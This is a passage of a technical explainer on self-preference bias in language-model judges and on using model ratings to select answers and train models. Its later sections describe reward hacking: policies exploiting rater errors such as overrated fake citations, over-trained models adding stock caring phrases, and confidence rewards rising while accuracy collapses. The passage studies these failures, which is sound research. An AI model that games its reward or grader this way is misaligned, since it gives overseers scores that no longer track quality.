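GPT-5 also wrote the best code, so its remaining bugs may have been harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 12.8. Harder-to-spot bugs are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though two programs can fail the same test because of bugs that differ in how obvious they are.

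The direction of the bias also varies. On medical conversations, GPT-5 rated its own text between 4 and 5 points too high on a 100-point scale, relative to its ratings of other models. Both Llama 4 models rated their own text more strictly than that of other models. The reference ratings came from a majority vote of five models, so they may contain errors those models share.

Criteria that name a fault increased self-preference on the medical conversations, so copying LaMDA's UNSAFE criterion may have the same effect. In a separate test on instruction following, asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all of them together. Developers who separate the criteria to reduce halo effects may therefore increase self-preference slightly.

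### Missing one's own mistakes

Roytburg's baseline removes errors that aren't self-preference, but these errors can still give a wrong answer to a user who relies on a self-rating. For example, on factual questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, the model gave another model's wrong answer a 43 percent chance of beating the right one.

A model can be expected to rate some of its own wrong answers as correct, because it uses the same weights to write and to rate them. If it answered wrongly because it lacked a fact or had learned a false one, the same gap or error is still there when it rates the answer.

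In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on tasks where the correct answer could be verified. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging answers to it, with correlations of 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code.

A judge can be reliable overall and still miss most of its own mistakes, as Qwen2.5-72B did on mathematics. In comparisons where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen was right 97 percent of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86 percent of the time. Both figures are possible because Qwen was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

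Models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they can correct in someone else's, so the argument's first premise, that mistakes come from missing knowledge, is often false. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in both settings and found that this "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent, and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent. A rating prompt might have a similar effect, since it also interrupts the text and prompts the model to reconsider it. But these experiments measured whether models corrected their errors as they continued writing, so they don't show that a model would give the erroneous text a low rating.

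A model can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so the argument is also wrong to assume that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Suppose someone asks which two prime numbers multiply to 8,633. Finding 89 and 97 takes many trial divisions, but a model can reject 83 and 103 from their last digits alone, because their product ends in 9 instead of 3.

Checking the year a village bridge opened is no easier than recalling it. A model that has learned 1874 instead of 1847 will write the wrong date and then rate it as correct. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on 73 percent of the factual questions where its answer was wrong and the other was right.

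The figure for mathematics was even higher, which is odd given that checking is the easier task. One likely reason is that many mathematical solutions have no shortcut like the last-digit test, so a judge has to redo the reasoning. Even a shortcut takes a few steps and helps only if the model carries them out, but the model can't write them down when the token score is read straight after the response.

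Models with different weights can still make the same mistakes. Pombal and colleagues looked at code tests that every model had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". They had 1,850 cases, each pairing one model's program with one test. Five judges from different model families had an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the right answer never varied, this agreement had to come from errors on the same items. The same analysis gave 0.31 for instructions about writing, such as avoiding commas, but it covered only 60 cases, or about five distinct instructions.

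### Recognition or predictability

Two early studies proposed different causes of self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, argued that it arises because models recognise their own writing. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answer tokens and averaged them over both orders of the summaries.

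GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5 percent of the time. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90 percent, and the models that recognised their own summaries best also favoured them most. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, the models saw a label naming the writer of each summary, and the names were sometimes swapped. In one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own.

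Recognition is a less convincing explanation when a model rates a single text, as LaMDA did. In that format, only GPT-4 could distinguish authors to any useful degree, and it almost never identified texts as its own, including those it had written. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for quality. When Roytburg and colleagues later controlled for it on the same collections, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 favoured its own worse summaries over other models' worse summaries.

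Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argued that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena in which people had chosen between two responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own response and 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other one. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested.

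This measure can be high even for an unbiased judge. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people pick the worse response a tenth of the time, whichever response is better. They will then choose GPT-4's response 82 times, correctly in 81 of them, and the other response 18 times, correctly in 9. A judge that always picks the better response will agree with people on 99 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, which gives it a bias score of 0.49. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88 percent of the pairs Wataoka and colleagues counted, so people's mistakes could account for much of the 0.520.

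The researchers' evidence about the cause of this bias is better. They measured how predictable a response was to a model by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability of the response's tokens. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Four of the six models tested favoured the response with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. When the gap in perplexity was the same, whether the judge had written one of the responses made little difference for most of the six. However, the researchers couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, so they tested this explanation only on models that were less biased than GPT-4.

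People may favour predictable text too. *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT* (Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz, 2025) compared ratings of news summaries with features such as length, reading difficulty and similarity to the article. Conditional perplexity, which measures how predictable a summary is given the article, correlated most strongly with both human and GPT ratings.

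This doesn't mean people like a summary because it is predictable. A summary that sticks to the article is usually better than one that strays, and it is also easier to predict from the article. The study also used Microsoft's Phi-2 to compute perplexity, so it measured how predictable the text was to an outside model, whereas Wataoka's explanation concerns text that is familiar to the judge. Still, the study shows why a correlation between a judge's ratings and perplexity isn't evidence of bias on its own, since only the part that goes beyond the human preference is bias.

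Predictability also explains only part of a judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity, which accounts for about 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

Pombal and colleagues tested familiarity and recognition as explanations for self-preference in nine judges. Familiarity alone should produce no self-preference when the judge's own code and other models' code are equally predictable. Yet among the most predictable quarter of programs, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to pass their own failing programs as other models'. Recognition made a larger difference, with a ratio of 1.88 for programs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

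That supports the recognition explanation, but a judge might also attribute a program to itself *because* the program looks correct. It would then pass the same programs that it attributes to itself, even if authorship had no influence on its ratings. The experiment with swapped names avoids this problem, but it shows only that models respond to a label, and most rating prompts don't contain one.

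The cause of the error matters for a system like LaMDA, which chooses among replies it wrote itself. If recognizing its own text leads the model to add 0.3 to every candidate's score, the ranking stays the same, and the error harms only decisions that use a fixed cut-off, such as the safety threshold. If the model gives predictable text higher scores, the most predictable candidates gain the most, and the system will tend to choose bland replies. Missed mistakes can also change the ranking, because they affect some candidates and not others.

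### Remedies and what they cost

Most of the tested remedies give up at least part of the saving from using one model.

| Remedy | Result | Keeps one set of weights? | Keeps the cached reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five judges | GPT-5's ratio on code falls from 20.2 to 4.2 | No | No |
| A second model rewrites all responses in one style | Llama-3.1-8B's excess preference falls from 18.7 to 7.2 points | No | No |
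| Replacing two words with synonyms | Less recognition and less preference for the judge's own wrong answers | Yes | Only up to the first change |
| A chain of thought before the verdict | Mixed | Yes | Yes, but the model has to write the reasoning |

The obvious remedy is to have a different model rate the text, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favour models from their own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them. A smaller model from the same developer may therefore be a poor choice. The vote of five judges significantly reduced the bias on code for four of the five, but its effect on writing instructions was too small to establish for any of them.

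Hiding the author's name has no downside, and most of the experiments above hid it. In a chat, however, a reply's position can reveal its author, because the model's own words appear in its own turns. A developer could instead quote the reply in the user's message, but could then no longer reuse the cached reply.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in each pair to disguise their style, which takes a second model and about as many new tokens as the original responses. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing only two words reduced both a model's recognition of its own text and its preference for its own wrong answers. But awkward synonyms can make any text less appealing, so this is evidence about authorship only if the same replacements don't also lower the ratings of other models' wrong answers.

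The evidence that reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference has weakened. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that it reduced models' preference for their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their own baseline, the results were inconsistent, and self-preference increased in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned about writing instructions. More reasoning made the verdicts slightly more accurate but didn't reduce self-preference.

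A developer can use a sample with human ratings to measure how much a model overrates its own replies, then subtract that amount from the model's ratings of them. In the first example, the developer would subtract 0.3 before comparing those ratings with ratings of other models' replies. The subtraction needs no second model or extra tokens, but it doesn't show which replies contain mistakes.

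## Using the scores to select answers and train the model

When a program uses scores to pick the best of several replies to the same message, the improvement in quality depends on how closely the scores match quality among those replies and on whether the scoring errors are random. Both also matter when developers train a model on the scores, but errors then do more damage because the model learns to write whatever scores well.

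### Choosing the best of several answers

Suppose a model writes $N$ replies to a message and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Let $S$ be a reply's score and $Q$ its quality, both measured in standard deviations from their averages for that message. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, quality splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

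$$Q=\rho S+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with an average of zero, independent of $S$. The program looks only at $S$, so $\varepsilon$ still averages zero in the reply it picks. The expected quality of that reply is therefore

$$\rho\,m_N,\qquad m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$. For 16 replies, $m_N$ is 1.77. Perfect scores would therefore gain 1.77 standard deviations of quality over a random choice, and scores with a correlation of 0.6 would gain $0.6\times1.77\approx1.06$.

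| Candidates | Perfect scores | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.63 |

Better scores can help as much as many more candidates. With 16 candidates, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 brings the gain to 1.41, the same as writing 64 candidates at a correlation of 0.6.

The last column uses the within-prompt correlation that Landesberg found for GPT-5. According to the formula, selection should achieve a share of the possible gain equal to that correlation, or 27 percent. Landesberg measured 21 percent, so the formula's estimate was somewhat too high in that case.

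It can be far too optimistic when the errors are systematic. Suppose one reply in 50 cites a study that doesn't exist. These replies are 2 standard deviations below average in quality, but their scores are 4 standard deviations above average because the citation looks authoritative. Among all other replies, scores still have a correlation of 0.6 with quality.

| Candidates | Chance of choosing a fake citation | Average quality of the chosen reply |
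|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.41 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.43 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.21 |
| 64 | 73% | −1.07 |

With more candidates, it becomes more likely that at least one contains a fake citation, and the program almost always selects that reply. Rating each reply several times would average out random errors but not this error. The correlation over all replies wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would still be 0.37, and the formula would still predict a gain of about 0.9 with 64 candidates. The safest check is to have people rate the replies that the program selects, at the number of candidates it will use.

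### Four ways to train on the scores

Selecting replies by score requires the model to generate many replies each time and leaves the model unchanged. Training can make the model more likely to produce a high-scoring reply on the first attempt. Developers have used ratings for training in several ways, some of which still involve a separate reward model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes using a language model's token probabilities to label training data for a separate model, called a preference model. The language model receives a conversation, two responses labelled (A) and (B), and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. If the renormalised probabilities of (A) and (B) are 0.8 and 0.2, the preference model learns to give response (A) an 80 percent chance of being better. The preference model then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

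The researchers produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness this way but still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Training on the probabilities worked much better than training on labels rounded to 0 or 1. With a chain of thought, most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave better results. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, lowering a label from 0.98 to 0.6 keeps the same response preferred but reduces the corresponding reward gap between the two responses from 3.9 to 0.4.

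*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with training on human labels, using Google's PaLM 2 models to write summaries. People preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human labels. When people compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each one half the time. Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have influenced people's choices, but both still beat it after a correction for length.

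Lee and colleagues also tested a direct variant without a trained reward model. An off-the-shelf model rates each new response from 1 to 10, and the expected score, rescaled from −1 to 1, becomes the reward. They introduced this variant partly because a reward model can become stale. The reward model is trained on the starting model's responses, and as training changes those responses, it has to score text unlike its training data.

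People preferred the direct variant's summaries to the starting model's 74 percent of the time. With a rater of the same size and a reward model in between, the figure was 68 percent, and the direct variant won 60 percent of comparisons between the two. On helpful dialogue, people preferred the direct variant's responses to the starting model's 66 percent of the time. In that experiment, the rater and the starting model had the same weights, so the result is good evidence that a model can improve by training on its own token scores. The training still needed two sets of weights, because the rater's stayed fixed while the other copy's changed.

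Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used written ratings instead. Their model writes several responses to a prompt and rates each one, and a program uses the ratings to form pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The model then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

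Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The updated model writes and rates the next batch of responses.

After three rounds of training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher than Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark is scored automatically, so the result is weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' human comparisons. Yuan and colleagues report that the model also became better at rating responses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that methods of this kind do poorly on mathematics.

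*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a rating prompt that awards up to five points, one for each condition a response meets, such as being relevant. These whole-number ratings are likely to tie often, and DPO can't learn from a tied pair.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) presents reward modelling as next-token prediction. The verifier is trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and the probability it assigns to a rating token such as "Yes" is the score. This resembles LaMDA's rating examples, but the labels can come from an answer key instead of crowdworkers. Yang and colleagues class this verifier as external because it is a separate model trained to check the generator's solutions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends the idea to subjects where a simple rule can't compare answers. Its verifier receives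 a reference answer, and its confidence in its verdict becomes the reward.

| Method | Use of the ratings | Separate trained reward model? | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* | Token scores label pairs of responses | Yes | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness |
| Lee and colleagues' direct variant | The expected score is the reward | No, but a frozen rater | The rater |
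| *Self-Rewarding Language Models* | Written ratings form pairs for DPO | No | The model being trained |
| *Generative Verifiers* | The probability of a rating token scores a solution | Yes, the verifier | Known correct answers |

### One network trained against an answer key

LaSeR, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2025, uses one network to write solutions and verify them. After the model finishes a solution, the program reads the probability of one particular next token and uses a formula to turn it into a score.

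The formula comes from treating the rating as a small reinforcement learning task. After solution $y$ to problem $x$, the model produces a rating token $z$ and gets a reward $r$ of 1 if the rating is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with strength $\beta_v$. The best possible result multiplies each token's original probability by $e^{r/\beta_v}$ and divides by a constant $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

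$$\pi(z\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)\,e^{r/\beta_v}}{Z}$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r=\beta_v\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y)}+\beta_v\log Z$$

If the rating token was extremely improbable to begin with, $Z$ is very close to 1 and the last term disappears. Yang and colleagues therefore chose a token that the model otherwise never uses in these tasks, such as one reserved for marking images. Its log-probability in the reference model hardly varies between solutions, so they replaced it with a constant, $c_{\text{ref}}$. The final score is

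$$r_s=\beta_v\left[\log\pi(z_c\mid x,y)-c_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

where $z_c$ is the chosen token.

For the two 7-billion-parameter models, $\beta_v$ was 0.1 and $c_{\text{ref}}$ was −23. A score of 0 then means a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, and a score of 1 means about 1 in 440,000. Both are too small to affect what the model writes. A common token would not work as well, because its probability could be too high. Yang and colleagues found that common tokens had probabilities below $e^{-9}$ at this position, but a probability of $e^{-9}$ would make $Z$ equal to $1+e^{-9}e^{10}\approx3.7$, and its logarithm would not be negligible.

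During training, a program compares each solution's final answer with the known answer and assigns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. The model is trained to solve the problems and to reduce the squared difference between this number and $r_s$. The token has no meaning before this training. LaSeR needs the known answers during training, but it doesn't need a separate reward model afterward.

Yang and colleagues compared LaSeR with ordinary GRPO training, a reinforcement learning method that compares each solution with others to the same problem. They measured rating quality as the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. The table gives averages over mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for a 72-billion-parameter reward model that rated the LaSeR models' solutions.

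| Model | Problems solved, GRPO | Problems solved, LaSeR | Rating quality, GRPO | Rating quality, LaSeR | Rating quality, 72B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8 | 77.6 | 76.8 |

The two 7-billion-parameter models rated their own solutions about as well as a reward model ten times their size. The GRPO models were prompted to rate their solutions but not trained to do so, so the comparison shows that training a model to rate is valuable, but not that an unused token works better than "Yes". Problem solving improved much less. Using the scores as a tenth of the training signal added 0.1 to 1.6 points compared with LaSeR without that step.

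The scores were more useful for combining answers. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. A majority vote picks 12, but a vote weighted by score picks 15, because the scores for 15 add up to 1.7 and those for 12 to only 0.6. Yang and colleagues found that weighted votes were more accurate than majority votes.

Correctness is a much narrower target than a named criterion such as interestingness. A program can check millions of final answers against an answer key. There is no answer key for "interesting", so LaSeR would need ratings from people, who often disagree. It would probably also need a different token for each criterion. Even for correctness, a right final answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is sound or clear.

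Performance dropped even on non-mathematical questions with right answers. Rating quality during training was only 65 to 70, and using the scores as part of the reward made the model worse, so Yang and colleagues left that step out. They suggest that the model was weaker on these subjects and that the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which replaced the rule-based check, made too many mistakes.

### How a score can rise while quality falls

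The equation behind LaSeR also shows why training can exploit errors more than selection does. If the reward is the score $S$ of a whole response, the best solution to the same kind of objective multiplies the response's original probability by $e^{S/\beta}$. In the example with fake citations, this gives the following averages.

| Strength of training, $1/\beta$ | Share of replies with a fake citation | Average score | Average quality |
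|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 2% | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 40% | 2.2 | −0.45 |
| 1.77 | 83% | 3.6 | −1.5 |

In the last row, the quality of the ordinary replies rises by 1.06, the same as when the program picks the best of 16. But replies with fake citations make up 83 percent of the total, compared with 28 percent under selection. Choosing from 16 candidates can make a reply at most 16 times as likely as before, while training at this strength multiplies the original probability of a reply with a score of 4 by more than 1,000, before rescaling.

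Real training stops short of this ideal solution but shows a similar pattern. *Constitutional AI* reports that over-trained models reacted too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. The preference model presumably rewarded a caring tone, which is easier to produce than a good answer. Rewording the principles and using 16 of them instead of one seemed to help.

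### The most accurate rater may not train the best model

A rater's accuracy on existing text doesn't show how well it will rate the text a model produces during training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two human-written stories had received more votes on Reddit. It was 79 percent accurate and served as the reference judge. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its verdicts and acted as raters while other models trained on the raters' preferences through DPO.

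Training the rater made a large difference. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter rater that answered without reasoning guided a model of the same size. The guided model's rating from the reference judge peaked at 961 Elo points with a trained rater and 476 with an off-the-shelf one. On the usual Elo scale, a 485-point gap means the stronger side wins about 94 percent of paired contests. Prompting a model to rate without training it for the task may therefore give up much of the possible gain, at least on a criterion as hard to define as the appeal of a story.

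Raters that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the reference judge on human-written stories more often than raters that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, training with the raters that answered immediately produced the better model. At their peak, the models trained with these raters led by an average of 126 Elo points across all eight settings. The two kinds of rater were also trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

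A comparison within a single training run avoids that problem. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning rater at several points as its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 percent. Training with the 79.2 percent version produced a better model than training with the final version, perhaps because the final version's errors, though fewer, were easier to exploit. In the invented example, too, fake citations appear in only 2 percent of replies, so misjudging them would hardly lower a rater's accuracy on ordinary text.

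These results are limited evidence about quality because the reference judge is from the same family as the raters and also answers without reasoning, so it may favour raters like itself. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the answer-only story in 42, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 percent of the highest-rated answer-only stories began with the same line. No people judged the stories, though they might well have objected to this repetition.

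### Probabilities or rankings as the reward

In *RRC*, Chenglong Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the method for turning a rater's judgement into a reward matters as much as the judgement. A common method compares each new response with one reference response and uses the probability that the new one is better as the reward. If the rater reasons first, this probability is often close to 0 or 1, as in *Constitutional AI*.

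GRPO can make the problem worse. It subtracts the average reward $\mu$ of a group of responses and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

In a group of two, probabilities of 0.998 and 0.999 become −1 and 1, just as 0.1 and 0.9 do, so a difference that may be pure noise affects training as much as a large one.

RRC uses only the order of the responses. In one version, the rater compares the responses in a group with each other, and each response's reward is its number of wins. In the other, it compares them with a set of responses from a fixed model. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that reasons before it answers, trained with raters of the same size.

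| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| Probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
| Probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |

Repeating each comparison eight times and taking the majority raised the best AlpacaEval2 result to 41.3, which is the figure the abstract gives.

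Rankings did better on all three benchmarks, but some of the gain may come from extra comparisons, because RRC uses several per response and the probability method uses one. Averaging the probabilities over the same comparisons would have helped test this. Chenglong Wang and colleagues also claim that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, which is only partly true. Four responses with qualities of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 2.0 would get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, as if they were evenly spaced.

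RRC also doesn't avoid a separate reward model. Its raters learned from about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons and had their own weights.

### Rewarding a model for being confident

Some methods reward the model for being certain of its answer, so they need neither a rater nor labels. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one that uses the response's log-probability as the reward. This is a likelihood score, so despite the title, the paper's guarantees don't carry over to ratings on a named criterion.

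Training on this reward strengthens preferences the model already has. When the current model is the reference and the scaling constant is 1, a perfect update squares every response's probability and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If two responses start at 0.60 and 0.40, the first reaches 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three, even if it is the worse response.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five confidence rewards on mathematics problems, mostly with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One rewarded answers that matched the majority of the model's own attempts. At first, training on this reward worked as well as training on the correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, this collapse came after about 1,000 training steps.

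The rewards all failed, but in different ways. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favoured very short solutions, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewards based on average certainty led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty declined more slowly.

When He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, its answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer. Confidence rewards therefore work when a model's confident answers are usually right. They can make the model more consistent in giving answers it already favours, but they don't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

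A model's rating of its own answers can do better when checking an answer is easier than producing one. He et al. tested this on puzzles that require reaching a target number from given numbers, such as making 41 from 5, 8 and 1 ($5\times8+1$). The model judged whether its own solutions were right, and those judgments served as the reward.

The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. He and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 as another system that uses self-verification for rewards, though it implements this differently. These results depend on how easy the check is, so they are weak evidence about a criterion like interestingness, where rating a reply may be no easier than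 writing one.

### Keeping the score tied to quality

Freezing the rater removes one way for scores to rise without the responses improving. If the same network writes and rates the responses, training it to write better can also raise the scores it gives. A uniform rise wouldn't affect comparisons between responses, but if scores rise most for the style the model is moving towards, its preference for its own writing can grow with each round. A frozen rater keeps giving the same response the same score, so the average can rise only if the responses change.

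A model in training can learn to exploit a rater's weaknesses even when the rater is frozen. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment with 4-billion-parameter models, the model guided by a trained reasoning rater with frozen weights fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501 by step 460.

Outside labels can correct errors that the model would otherwise reinforce. LaSeR gets them from an answer key, but a single good example for each prompt may also help. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, ask a stronger model for one answer to each prompt. The smaller model then scores its own candidates with that answer in view. If a candidate's score is $r_k$ above the stronger model's answer, its share of the training signal is proportional to

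$$\sigma(\gamma r_k)\,e^{r_k/\tau}$$

where $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are positive constants. With both set to 1, candidates that score 0, 1 and 2 points below the stronger answer get about 81, 16 and 3 percent. Kou and colleagues prove that this formula preserves the order of the scores, but the proof doesn't show that the order is right. The smaller model still makes that judgement, with an example to guide it.

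Keeping the trained model close to its starting point also limits exploitation, but it can reduce the gains from training. In the story experiments, the loosest limit gave the best results, peaking at 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the tightest in the part of the data that allows the comparison. He et al. found that changing the limit could delay the collapse under confidence rewards but not prevent it. A loose limit is therefore safer with a well-trained rater than with a reward that uses no outside information.

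Early stopping keeps the gains made before quality declines, but the score may keep rising after that point, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They need a separate measure, such as human ratings of the model's current replies, collected at regular intervals. Another option is to train on very little data. In He and colleagues' tests with majority voting, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Training on 32 problems improved results on other mathematics tests even when the majority answer to those problems was almost always wrong, probably because so few examples changed the model only slightly.
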